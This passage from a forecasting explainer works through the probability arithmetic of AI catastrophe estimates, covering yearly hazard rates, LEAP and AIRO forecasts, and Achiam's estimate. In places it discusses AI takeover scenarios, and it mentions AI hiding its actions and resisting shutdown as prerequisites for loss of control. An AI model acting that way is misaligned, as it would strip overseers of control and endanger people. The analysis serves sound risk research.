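When the rate changes from year to year, each year has its own factor. Christiano's September figures are a simple case. He gave 4% for the first year and 15% for all three, so the rate for each of the other two years has to satisfy

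0.96 × (1 − *h*)² = 0.85, which gives *h* ≈ 0.059.

So he expected the yearly risk to rise from 4% to about 6%. His ten-year figure must then be at least 15%, whatever happens after 2029. If the yearly risk stayed at 6% until 2036, his ten-year figure would be about 44%. But he may expect most of the danger to pass before then, in which case 44% is far too high.

### Spreading a century's risk over its decades

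People often have only a figure for 2100 and want one for the next ten years. The easy method assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning the same risk every year. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, a web page that maps possible AI futures, does this with the extinction forecasts from the 2022 tournament. It spreads the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% over 75 years, which gives about 1 in 2,500 and 1 in 20,000 a year. Globaia compares these with the 1 in 10,000 annual risk that regulators tolerate for an existing dam.

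Those rates are correct as averages over the century but could be badly wrong for any particular year because, unlike the dam, AI that could kill everyone does not exist yet. Suppose the experts thought their whole 3% would fall in the ten years from 2041 to 2050. The yearly risk would be zero through 2040, about 1 in 330 during those ten years and zero afterwards, which still averages 1 in 2,500 over 75 years. A forecast for the ten years from 2026 would be 0%, but spreading the risk evenly would give 0.4%.

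The same problem affects comparisons between forecasters. In *Is The World Ending?*, an article about a Lancet Commission report that uses the 2022 forecasts, Anderson (2026) observes that Hubinger's 10% for a decade is over three times what the AI experts gave for the entire century. The gap for Hubinger's own decade is probably much wider. If the experts' risk were spread evenly over the years, their figure for ten years would be 0.4%, and Hubinger's would be about 25 times as high. The ratio would be as low as three only if the experts had expected all the danger to fall in that decade. They also answered before ChatGPT came out, and might answer differently now.

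### The yearly rates behind the AIRO forecasts

Forecasts that cover several dates are much safer to work from. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which collects forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. On 10 September 2026, the median forecast for the chance of a global catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

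Getting a yearly rate for 2031 to 2050 takes two steps. The chance of no such catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 0.9953, and by the end of 2050 it is 0.94. So the chance of getting through the twenty years, for a world that reaches 2031 safely, is

0.94 ÷ 0.9953 ≈ 0.9444.

The twentieth root of 0.9444 is about 0.9971, so the risk is 0.29% a year. The same method gives 0.11% a year up to the end of 2030 and 0.14% a year after 2050.

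The 0.11% is itself an average of rates that rise steeply. The risk is only 0.01% in the first 12 months, so it has to average 0.14% a year for the rest of the period to 2030, fourteen times as high. The annual rate doubles after 2030 and halves after 2050. Spreading the 12.3% evenly would give 0.18% every year, which is 18 times the estimate for the first year, and would put the total by 2050 at 4.2% instead of 6%.

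The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of human experts, LEAP, answered a similar question in May and June 2026. They gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They also answered for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people. The institute reports 0.08%, 1% and 2% for the slow scenario, and 1%, 5% and 10% for the rapid one. The table gives all of these as average yearly rates.

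| Period | AIRO | LEAP experts | LEAP, slow progress | LEAP, rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey date to end of 2030 | 0.11% | 0.07% | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.29% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The rise in the AIRO rates makes sense if the dangerous systems don't exist yet and will probably appear after 2030. The LEAP answers support this explanation. In the slow world, the rate more than doubles after 2030, but in the rapid world, where very capable AI exists by 2030, it doesn't rise.

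The fall after 2050 could mean that the danger passes because people learn to control AI, build defences against its misuse or agree not to develop the most dangerous kinds. But a forecaster who expects no such improvement can also estimate a falling yearly risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is dangerous, with a 5% risk of catastrophe every year, and a 50% chance that it is harmless. The risk in the first year is 2.5%. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the chance that AI is dangerous has dropped to about 26%, and the yearly risk to 1.3%. The estimate falls even though AI has not changed, because surviving that long is evidence that it is harmless.

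I would be wrong to read much into small differences here, as would anyone else.

The LEAP medians are round numbers, and if the experts' median for 2100 had been 6% instead of 5%, their rate would hardly fall after 2050. AIRO's medians for different dates may come from different models, so the rise and fall in the rate may not match any one model's forecast. For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

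Disagreements are also easier to see over short periods than long ones. Christiano's 4% for the next year, published one day before AIRO's 0.01%, is 400 times as high. By the end of 2030 the gap is at least thirtyfold, since his 15% covers only the first three years. Some of the gap could arise because Christiano estimates the chance of losing control, while AIRO estimates the chance that a tenth of humanity dies. Losing control needn't kill that many people, and any deaths might come after the first year. But this hardly explains the whole gap, since Christiano writes that "most people could die".

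### Asking for the year instead

A forecaster can also choose a probability and estimate the year by which the risk will reach it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, asked some of them how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others for the year by which its probability would reach a given level. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same curve of probability over time, whichever question they were asked.

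*AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts should headline the year by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, rather than the usual 50%. Anyone who prepares for the median date has a 50% chance of being late, which the post considers unacceptable when the whole world is at stake. It adapts an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, arguing that if astronomers saw a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing far more than it is doing about AI.

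The post suggests asking experts in which year the chance of AGI reaches 10%, and how likely doom is if AGI arrives in that year. The second question is useful because people may think AGI would be more dangerous if it arrived early, when there had been less time for safety research.

Commenters mostly criticized the evidence for the post's claim of a growing consensus that AGI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. The post had cited an estimate by the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky of more than 10% within 14 years. One commenter objected that this estimate covered a longer period and was only one person's view. The author conceded that it might mean 6% or 7% in ten years (assuming the same chance each year gives 7%), but thought the difference too small to change what anyone should do. Another commenter reported a chance of about 8% by 2032, from a 2019 survey.

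*AI Risk timelines* (2026), posted in January by the same author, announced that the 10% year had arrived. It used an aggregate of public forecasts that gave roughly a 10% chance of AGI before 2027, and called for a global treaty banning superintelligence. A commenter pointed out that some of those forecasts concerned a "weak AGI" that has to pass a Turing test, do well on a school maths exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and learn an old video game. A system could do all that without being dangerous. The author replied that a single system had to do all four, which would make it general enough to do much else, including AI research. The commenter objected that a developer could train a single network on just those four tasks. Another reader put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 below 1 in 10,000.

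I think most readers would agree that the commenter has the stronger argument about the video game, but it doesn't refute the broader case for early deadlines.

 A city doesn't wait until a flood is as likely as not before it builds a wall.

When the 10% refers to catastrophe, the format works poorly for forecasters who think the risk is low. Christiano's September figures reach 10% in about the autumn of 2028, and Hubinger's some time before September 2036. At the rates worked out above, AIRO's forecast reaches it around 2082. The LEAP experts give only 5% by 2100, so their forecast doesn't reach 10% this century. When the yearly risk is low, the date is also very sensitive to the threshold. A threshold of 9% instead of 10% would make AIRO's date about eight years earlier. A lower threshold, such as 1%, works better for cautious forecasters, because AIRO reaches it in late 2032 and the LEAP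 experts in about 2039.

### Inside a ten-year window

Ten years is a reasonable length for a forecast that people are meant to act on. Many of the people now running AI companies and governments will still be working when it ends, and most forecasters will live to see whether they were right. Ten years also leaves time for AI to become much more capable, which one year mostly doesn't. Using the same period for different dangers lets officials compare them with AI. According to RAND (2024), a 2022 US law requires the government to assess global catastrophic risk from threats that include AI and asteroids. A yearly average suits asteroids well because their risk hardly changes from one decade to the next, but for AI, a ten-year total requires fewer assumptions about how the risk changes from year to year.

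But a single total doesn't show when the danger comes. Two people can both give 10% for the ten years to September 2036, one because they think the risk is about 1% every year and the other because they expect that superintelligence will probably arrive in 2035. The first should give about 4% by the end of 2030 and the second almost nothing, so they would disagree about how much time there is to prepare. The second may also expect far more danger in 2037 and 2038, just outside the window, than in all the years before.

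The end of the window is also ambiguous for slow disasters. The deaths in a global catastrophe can be spread over five years. If they begin in 2029, they might not exceed a tenth of humanity until 2032, so a forecast "by 2030" has to specify whether the catastrophe must have started or finished by then.

Takeover makes this worse, because the event that settles humanity's fate can come years before the deaths. Suppose the risk of takeover is 3% a year, and half of all takeovers lead to extinction exactly five years later. The chance of a takeover within ten years is

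1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26,

or 26%, so there is a 13% chance that within ten years humanity is on course for extinction. But only takeovers in the first five years can finish killing people before the window closes. The chance of extinction within the ten years is therefore

0.5 × (1 − 0.97⁵) ≈ 0.07,

or 7%. Someone deciding what to do about AI in the next ten years needs the 13%, because after a takeover it would be too late to prevent the deaths. A forecaster asked only about extinction by 2036 would correctly answer 7%.

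## What changes when AGI is assumed

The takeover example above used a 3% risk in every year from 2026, as if AI able to take over the world already existed. Someone who thinks it doesn't exist yet has to make two estimates: how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives before the window closes, and how likely it is if AGI doesn't. The law of total probability combines them. With *T* for the end of the window,

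The probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by date *T* is the average of its probabilities with and without AGI by *T*, weighted by how likely each case is: P(catastrophe by *T*) = P(AGI by *T*) × P(catastrophe by *T* given AGI by *T*) + P(no AGI by *T*) × P(catastrophe by *T* given no AGI by *T*).

The sum for the gardener's tomato seedlings was the same, with frost in place of AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by September 2036. She puts the risk of catastrophe by that date at 15% if it arrives and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is

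0.40 × 0.15 + 0.60 × 0.005 = 0.063,

or about 6%. If she told a journalist 15% and forgot to mention the assumption, she would be overstating her own estimate by a factor of more than two.

People who worry mainly about takeover often treat the last term as zero. They have some support from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Scribner cites for the view that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. But people can do a lot of harm with AI that falls well short of AGI. For example, a system that is good at biology could help a terrorist design a virus even if it couldn't do a lawyer's job.

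If a forecaster thinks AGI will probably arrive after the period ends, the futures without AGI can contribute nearly as much to the total risk as the futures with it. For example, the forecaster might put the chance of AGI within the period at 5%, and the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it arrives and 0.1% if it doesn't. The futures with AGI then add 0.1 percentage points to the total, and the futures without it add 0.095.

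### Three ways to assume AGI

The phrase "if AGI arrives" doesn't specify when. A forecaster might assume that AGI arrives during the period, that it arrives at some time, or that it already exists when the period begins. The same person can give very different estimates under these three assumptions.

A forecaster might see no risk of an AI-caused catastrophe before AGI and a 3% risk in each year after it. They give AGI a 4% chance of arriving at the start of each of the ten years from September 2026, or 40% in total. They give it a 40% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving.

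| What they assume | Their probability of catastrophe by September 2036 |
| --- | --- |
| AGI exists in September 2026 | 26% |
| AGI arrives by September 2036 | 15% |
| AGI arrives at some time | 8% |
| Nothing | 6% |

If AGI exists at the start of the ten-year period, it could cause a catastrophe in any of the ten years. If it arrives during the period, it is present for only five or six of those years on average. If it arrives eventually, with no date assumed, there is an even chance that it comes too late to do any harm by 2036.

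This person's estimate is again 26% if the ten years start when AGI arrives, as Christiano counted them in 2023, because AGI exists throughout that period. But the correct figure to multiply by the 40% chance of AGI by 2036 is the 15%. Multiplying 40% by 26% would give over 10%, which is too high because it treats AGI that arrives in 2035 as if it had existed since 2026.

### Joshua Achiam's one in a million

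The formula helps make sense of one of the lowest estimates from anyone at a leading AI company. It came from Joshua Achiam, who became OpenAI's head of mission alignment in 2024, responsible for keeping the whole company focused on its mission. People usually report his estimate as a one in a million chance that misaligned AGI, meaning AGI with goals its developers didn't intend, kills everyone by 2032.

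His original post, from 11 November 2022, has a different number: "P(Misaligned AGI doom by 2032): <1e-6%". 1e-6 is one in a million, and the percent sign divides that by another hundred, so read literally, Achiam was claiming a chance of less than one in 100 million. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the post in this form in *AI #84*, as does a reader commenting on *AI #83*, an earlier issue of the same newsletter.

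The figure of one in a million comes from a clarification by Achiam, which Mowshowitz reproduced a week later in *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* after showing Achiam a draft. It puts the chance of "everyone dead in 10 years" at 1e-6, with no percent sign. Achiam probably added the percent sign to the other figure by mistake, so the arithmetic below uses one in a million. He could have meant both figures, though, because people might all die of something other than AI, and misaligned AGI might account for only a hundredth of the total risk.

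Mowshowitz at first took the post to mean that Achiam didn't think misalignment was a real danger. He apologised after finding other statements, including one from 2023 in which Achiam called existential risk "real, even if unlikely". In the 2022 post, Achiam had also put the chance of a large AI accident, smaller in scale than Covid-19, at about 3% by 2032, which is 30,000 times his figure for everyone dying.

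Misaligned AGI can kill everyone by 2032 only if AGI arrives by then, AI takes over, and the takeover kills everyone in time. The estimate is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(AGI by 2032) × P(takeover by 2032 given AGI by 2032) × P(everyone dead by 2032 given such a takeover).

If any one factor is tiny, the product is tiny. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked Achiam which factor it was and offered four possible explanations.

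He might think that AGI won't exist by 2032. If that were the only reason for his low estimate, and he thought AGI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone by the deadline, he would have to put the chance of AGI by 2032 at one in 100,000. We then couldn't infer from his estimate how dangerous he thinks AGI is. Some evidence supports this reading, since he wrote the day after the post that other people's "claimed timelines and probabilities" were far out of touch with reality. But one in 100,000 is an extreme figure for a technology that many of his colleagues were trying to build.

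He might expect AGI by 2032 but think that only AI much smarter than people could take over, and that such AI will come later. In 2023 he said that a "hard take off", a very fast jump from human-level AI to something far beyond it, was extremely unlikely. Someone with this view would barely raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe if they learned that AGI had arrived, though they might raise it a great deal for superintelligence.

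A third possibility is that Achiam thinks misalignment will cause problems, but nothing as bad as takeover. The commenter guessed this, and it fits Achiam's clarification, which describes people using a helpful, aligned AGI to solve a scientific problem and then building a superweapon with the solution. If so, he would be optimistic about misalignment regardless of when he expected AGI to arrive, but would still worry about what people might do with AGI.

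Or he might find takeover plausible but doubt that it would kill everyone by 2032. He could put the probability of takeover at 10% if he thought a takeover had only a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone by then. Mowshowitz similarly notes that Achiam's figure covers only humans being physically dead by 2032, and leaves out a world where everyone is still alive at that point but certain to be killed later. The commenter also thinks a takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone, though it would very likely kill billions.

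To tell these apart, the commenter asked Achiam for the probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI, given AGI by 2032. Assuming AGI by 2032 means that doubt about when it arrives can't be a reason for a low answer. The takeover has no deadline and can involve later, more powerful systems, so it doesn't matter if superintelligence comes after 2032. "Violent" requires only that many people die or come to harm. If Achiam still answered one in a million, he would have to think misalignment won't be bad enough to cause a takeover.

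The reasons could also combine. Someone who gives 1% to each of the three probabilities arrives at exactly one in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

The second number has to be the probability of takeover *given* that AGI has arrived by 2032, an event this person thought had a 1% chance. If it happened, they would have been badly wrong about AI and should trust their other low numbers less, even though none of the numbers looks absurd by itself. Mowshowitz objected that nobody can be sure enough of their picture of AI to justify one in a million. The law of total probability supports his objection. If there is a 1% chance that Achiam's whole picture is wrong, and a 1% risk of everyone dying by 2032 if it is, that possibility alone contributes one in 10,000 to the total risk, a hundred times Achiam's estimate.

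### LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios

Achiam gave a single number without breaking it into its components. LEAP's Wave 9 survey, conducted in May and June 2026, asked the same respondents to estimate the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe with and without an assumption about AI progress.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's slow scenario, AI is still only an assistant in 2030. The rapid scenario requires more than AGI as most people use the term, because AI must also match the best humans at physical work. The panel's 2025 description of the rapid scenario also included AI writing prize-worthy novels and finishing years of research in days or weeks.

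| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid ÷ slow | No assumption | Implied weight on rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 2% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 5% | 38% |

The percentages in the slow, rapid and no-assumption columns are the median expert's forecasts, and the other two columns follow from them. The institute's headline figure of a "roughly 5x" increase in risk is right for 2050 and 2100, but the risk by 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress. If the yearly risk is constant between 2031 and 2050, the risk for the ten years to September 2036 is about six times as high under rapid progress (2.2% against 0.3%).

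The ratio probably falls over time because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. A world with slow progress until then could still get AGI in 2038, so the slow forecasts for 2050 and 2100 include some of the danger from AGI. Only the slow forecast for 2030, 0.08%, is close to the no-AGI term in the formula. If AI first matches the best humans in the middle of 2030, the rapid forecast for that year, 1%, covers only six months after AGI and is a poor estimate of the risk over the ten years after it.

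In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

The experts also gave probabilities for a catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median was 15% by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median with no assumption about progress was 10%, which also leaves 5%. For slow progress, the institute reports AI's share of the total, roughly 30%. If the 2% for AI is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, and about 5% again comes from other causes. So the experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to add a lot of risk from AI without much reducing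 the risk from other causes.

### The implied chance of rapid progress

If slow and rapid were the only possibilities, the law of total probability would show how likely the experts think rapid progress is. Call that probability *w*. For 2030,

0.3 = *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0.08, so *w* = 0.22 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.24.

The same calculation gives a weight of 25% for 2050 and 38% for 2100. A consistent forecaster would get the same weight each time, because all three forecasts depend on how far AI has progressed by 2030. The 38% could come from rounding, since the weight would be 25% if the median for 2100 with no assumption had been 4% instead of 5%.

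But this is only a rough check, because the median answers to different questions may be inconsistent, even when each person's answers are consistent. For example, three people on a panel might all give rapid progress a 25% chance.

| Forecaster | Slow | Rapid | No assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| Ben | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Chloe | 4% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 2% | 4% | 2% |

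Each row is consistent, but the panel's median overall estimate equals its median estimate for slow progress, which implies zero weight on rapid progress. The problem is worst when people disagree a lot, as LEAP's experts do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

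There may also be a middle scenario, such as "moderate progress" in LEAP's 2025 survey. Suppose the experts give 10% to rapid progress, 40% to slow progress and 50% to the middle scenario, where the risk of catastrophe by 2030 is 0.34%. The total risk is still 0.3%, but the weight on rapid progress is 10% instead of 24%. If the middle scenario is at least as dangerous as the slow one, a consistent forecaster with the same total and the same risks under rapid and slow progress could give rapid progress at most 24%.

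LEAP's 2025 survey reports 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030, but this figure measures something different from the 24%, and their closeness is probably a coincidence. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the experts predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first described this as a 23% chance, then changed the wording after a reader pointed out that the question had asked for something else. A predicted share can differ greatly from a chance, since an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give no chance to a majority choosing it.

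### What has to happen for AGI to have arrived

LEAP asked about AGI by name in its previous survey, in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a stricter standard, "top human performance", so the report contains two versions of AGI.

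The forecast comes true only if more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that such a system exists. AI that does all this work would therefore not count as AGI if a company kept it for its own use, or if it cost twenty times as much as people do. If either system caused a catastrophe, the formula would count it as a catastrophe without AGI, as it would any catastrophe that happened before the panel voted.

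Other definitions could make this effect much larger. Suppose a forecaster defines AGI as AI that has automated 90% of jobs. A system capable of this might exist for years before it happened, because employers take time to reorganise and some laws require a human to do the work.

Imagine 100 equally likely futures for the next ten years. In 40 of them, AI meets LEAP's definition and the panel promptly agrees that it does. Catastrophe follows in eight of those 40 and does not happen in the other 60. In ten of the 40, AI also automates 90% of jobs. One of those ten then ends in catastrophe. The other seven catastrophes happen before automation reaches that level.

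| What counts as AGI | Chance of AGI | Risk given AGI | Risk given no AGI | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of the panel agrees that it exists | 40% | 20% | 0% | 8% |
| AI has automated 90% of jobs | 10% | 10% | 7.8% | 8% |

The total risk doesn't change, but the conditional probability halves, because a world has to survive for a while before 90% of its jobs are automated. The conditional probability could instead rise if the danger came from people relying on AI for nearly everything. Five of the eight catastrophes might then follow mass automation, and the risk given AGI would be 50% on the jobs definition.

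So two people who disagree about the risk "given AGI" may still agree about every one of the 100 futures. Multiplying one person's 40% chance of AGI by the other's 10% risk would be a mistake, because it gives 4%, half the 8% they both believe.

### Assuming AGI and causing it

LEAP's forecast of the risk by 2030 is more than nine-tenths lower with slow AI progress (0.08%) than with rapid progress (1%). Slowing AI down would not necessarily reduce the risk by that much, because the two forecasts compare worlds that also differ in other ways. A world where AI advances quickly may have weaker regulation, less preparation and fiercer competition between companies or governments, and some of these would make it more dangerous at any speed.

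Suppose governments are racing to build AI in half of all possible futures. Rapid progress happens in 80% of the futures with a race and 20% of the futures without one. The risk of catastrophe is:

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With a race | 6% | 9% |
| Without a race | 2% | 3% |

In either kind of future, going from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by 1.5. But most of the rapid futures have a race, and most of the slow ones don't. The forecasts given each speed are therefore

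rapid: 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 3% = 7.8%

slow: 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.8%.

A slowdown that left the race in place would cut the risk by a third, while ending the race without changing the speed would cut it by two-thirds. A minister who saw only the rapid and slow forecasts might expect a slowdown alone to cut the risk by nearly two-thirds, because the rapid forecast is 2.8 times the slow one.

The comparison can also make speed look less harmful than it is. This would happen if companies moved fastest in the futures where safety research had already succeeded, because rapid futures would then be better prepared than slow ones.

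Regulation probably affects LEAP's numbers. The median expert gave a 25% chance that a government would restrict an AI release by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. If such restrictions slow AI down, they will be less common in worlds with rapid progress by 2030. An expert who imagines rapid progress may then also be imagining that governments did little, and the 1% would include the danger from their inaction. But the experts' reasons were partly causal, since they wrote that speed itself leaves less time to adapt. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress, which seems about right.

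Holding the technology fixed and varying everything else is one way to separate these influences. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios on three technological paths, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off. It treats adoption, job losses and cooperation between countries as separate uncertainties, so the same technology can lead to different futures. LEAP's experts had to average over all such differences. Researchers could instead ask experts for the risk in each scenario and compare the scenarios that differ only in their technology.

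Some forecasters do estimate the effect of a choice. Christiano's coin flip was his estimate of what would happen, as Wilkins quotes him, "if we said we're just going to build this as quickly as we can", which people could decide to do or not. Constantin reports that Christiano also thinks AI companies should stop their work on algorithms "right now". That is good advice only if stopping lowers the risk, and we couldn't learn whether it does from a forecast that merely assumed slow progress.

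The same caution applies to the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Worlds with rapid progress might also be richer for other reasons, or spend more on medicine, so faster AI may not account for all 1.15 million fewer deaths.

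Conditional forecasts are still the right ones for someone who can't influence AI and wants to know what to expect. If AGI arrives in 2029, a city planner should shift their expectations towards the forecasts that assume early AGI. AGI's arrival would also be evidence about how governments and companies had behaved, which the planner would want to take into account.

### AIRO and a higher capability score

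AIRO, the institute's set of forecasts by AI models, makes a much weaker assumption than the arrival of AGI. Each model first predicts the highest score any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI. It then forecasts the risk if the score is above its median prediction, and the risk if it is below.

On 10 September 2026, the models' median prediction for 10 March 2027 was a score of 176. Each model also forecast the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 assuming a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one in four chance of being exceeded. The Forecasting Research Institute estimates that this assumption raised the forecasts by a factor of 1.42 across the models. The same increase would raise AIRO's overall forecast from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

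An increase by a factor of 1.42 is a large response to a modest surprise six months away. For comparison, LEAP's experts more than tripled their estimate for 2030, from 0.3% to 1%, when they assumed that AI would match or surpass the best humans. Multiplying by 1.42 repeatedly for higher scores is not a reliable way to estimate the effect of AGI, because the models were asked about only one step and might respond quite differently to the next.

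To be consistent, the models' forecasts must also fall for low scores. If the risk were 1.42 times the overall estimate across the upper half of possible scores, it would have to be 0.58 times the overall estimate across the lower half for the average to equal the overall estimate. This is only an approximation, because the actual 1.42 applies to one point in the upper half.

The factor of 1.42 combines any danger a better model would add with what a high score in March 2027 would suggest about AI progress. Such a score would suggest that investment was growing faster than expected, or that a new training method had worked, and either would affect what AI could do by 2030. The factor therefore doesn't measure the harm a company would do by releasing a better model.

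Unlike AGI, this condition is defined by a score on a set date, so anyone will be able to check it on 10 March 2027. If the highest score is near the models' 75th percentile, AIRO's estimate for 2030 should be roughly 40% higher than it would otherwise have been, after allowing for the shorter window and other news. If the estimate has hardly changed, the models poorly predicted how faster progress would affect it. In either case, the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 could still be very different from 0.47%.

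## Combining the date of AGI with the risk that follows

The capability score in AIRO's models only required a forecast six months ahead, but AGI could arrive next year, next century or never. The total-probability formula accounts for this by using the risk of catastrophe by 2036 given that AGI arrives by 2036. That risk is hard to judge directly because it depends on both how dangerous AGI is and how long before 2036 it arrives. A forecaster can estimate these separately and combine them.

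### Arrival, delay and eventual risk

The model has three inputs, with time measured in years from today:

- *f*(*a*), the arrival distribution, which is how likely AGI is to arrive *a* years from now;
- *q*, the probability that AGI eventually leads to catastrophe, however long that takes;
- *G*(*s*), the probability that the delay between AGI and the catastrophe is *s* years or less, if a catastrophe is coming.

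For a window of *T* years,

P(catastrophe by *T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*a*) · *q* · *G*(*T* − *a*) d*a*.

If AGI arrives *a* years into the *T*-year window, *T* − *a* years are left. For each possible arrival date in the window, the formula multiplies the probability of that date by the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe and by the chance that the catastrophe happens in the time left. It then adds up the results.

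Take a ten-year window, and suppose that AGI is as likely as not to arrive within seven years. If the hazard rate is constant, that means about a 9.4% chance each year. Let *q* be 20%, and let the delay average five years, also with a constant hazard rate, so that half of all delays are shorter than three and a half years but some last longer than ten. AGI then has a 7.7% chance of arriving in the third year, which leaves about seven and a half years. Some 78% of delays are that short, so the third year contributes

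0.077 × 0.20 × 0.78 ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 percentage points. The tenth year contributes only 0.07 points, because AGI that arrives then has about six months in which to cause a catastrophe. All ten years together give 7.9%.

Waiting times with a constant hazard rate follow what statisticians call an exponential distribution. When arrival and delay are both exponential, the integral has an exact solution:

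P = *q* × [1 − (*μ*e^(−*λT*) − *λ*e^(−*μT*)) ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)],

where *λ* is 0.693 divided by the median arrival time and *μ* is 1 divided by the average delay. The table uses it for four arrival times and keeps everything else the same. The last column extends the window to the end of 2100, which is 74 years away.

| Median arrival | AGI within ten years | Catastrophe within ten years | Risk given AGI within ten years | Catastrophe by 2100 |
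| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 90% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 20% |
| 7 years | 63% | 7.9% | 12.6% | 20% |
| 14 years | 39% | 4.7% | 12.0% | 19% |
| 24 years | 25% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 17% |

If AGI arrives within the ten-year window, the risk of a catastrophe before the window ends is about 12% to 14% in every row. This is well below the full 20% because some catastrophes would come later. The risk varies little between rows because AGI that arrives within the window does so, on average, with roughly half of it left. The risk would be 11.4% if AGI were equally likely to arrive at any moment in the window, and 17.3% if AGI arrived today. Multiplying the 63% chance of AGI by the full 20% would overstate the ten-year risk as 12.6% instead of 7.9%.

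The table also shows how a person can hold a high estimate for the century and a low one for the decade. If the median arrival date for AGI is 24 years away, the risk is 17% by 2100 but only 2.9% within ten years. Moving the median from 3 years away to 24 cuts the ten-year risk by more than a factor of four but hardly changes the risk by 2100.

### What happens during the delay

The five-year average delay was an arbitrary choice, and the result depends heavily on it. If the median arrival of AGI is seven years away, an average delay of one year would raise the ten-year risk from 7.9% to 11.8%, and an average delay of ten years would lower it to 5.2%.

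Some old evidence supports long delays. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a 2012–13 survey of 170 people, most of them AI researchers. Respondents estimated how soon superintelligence would follow AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within 30. An exponentially distributed delay averaging about 22 years fits both answers, and if catastrophe could happen only after superintelligence, this delay would cut the 7.9% to 2.9%. But few of these people had seen AI do any professional work, and many researchers now expect AI to speed up its own development.

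Paul Christiano must have in mind a much shorter delay between superintelligence and takeover. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that without any slowdown there is a one in three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government arrives within a year. Christiano also put the risk of takeover in that year nearer 10% than 1%. If superintelligence were equally likely to arrive at any point in the year and the delay averaged five years, the takeover risk for the year could not exceed about 3%, even if every such system eventually took over. If half of them eventually take over, a 10% risk requires an average delay of about five months. Such a short delay is less surprising because he measures it from the arrival of a system already strong enough to overthrow a government, and much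 of what other people count as delay has passed by then.

The same AI could reach several milestones years apart. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) separates the time until AI has some capability, until it takes over AI research, until humans can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge and until everyone is dead. A forecaster can measure the delay from any of the early milestones to any of the later ones, but *f* and *G* must use the same early milestone. Suppose an easier definition of AGI moves the median arrival from seven years to five. With *G* unchanged, the ten-year risk in the example rises from 7.9% to 9.8%. But a new definition can't make the catastrophe come sooner, so the delay should get longer by as much as the arrival got earlier.

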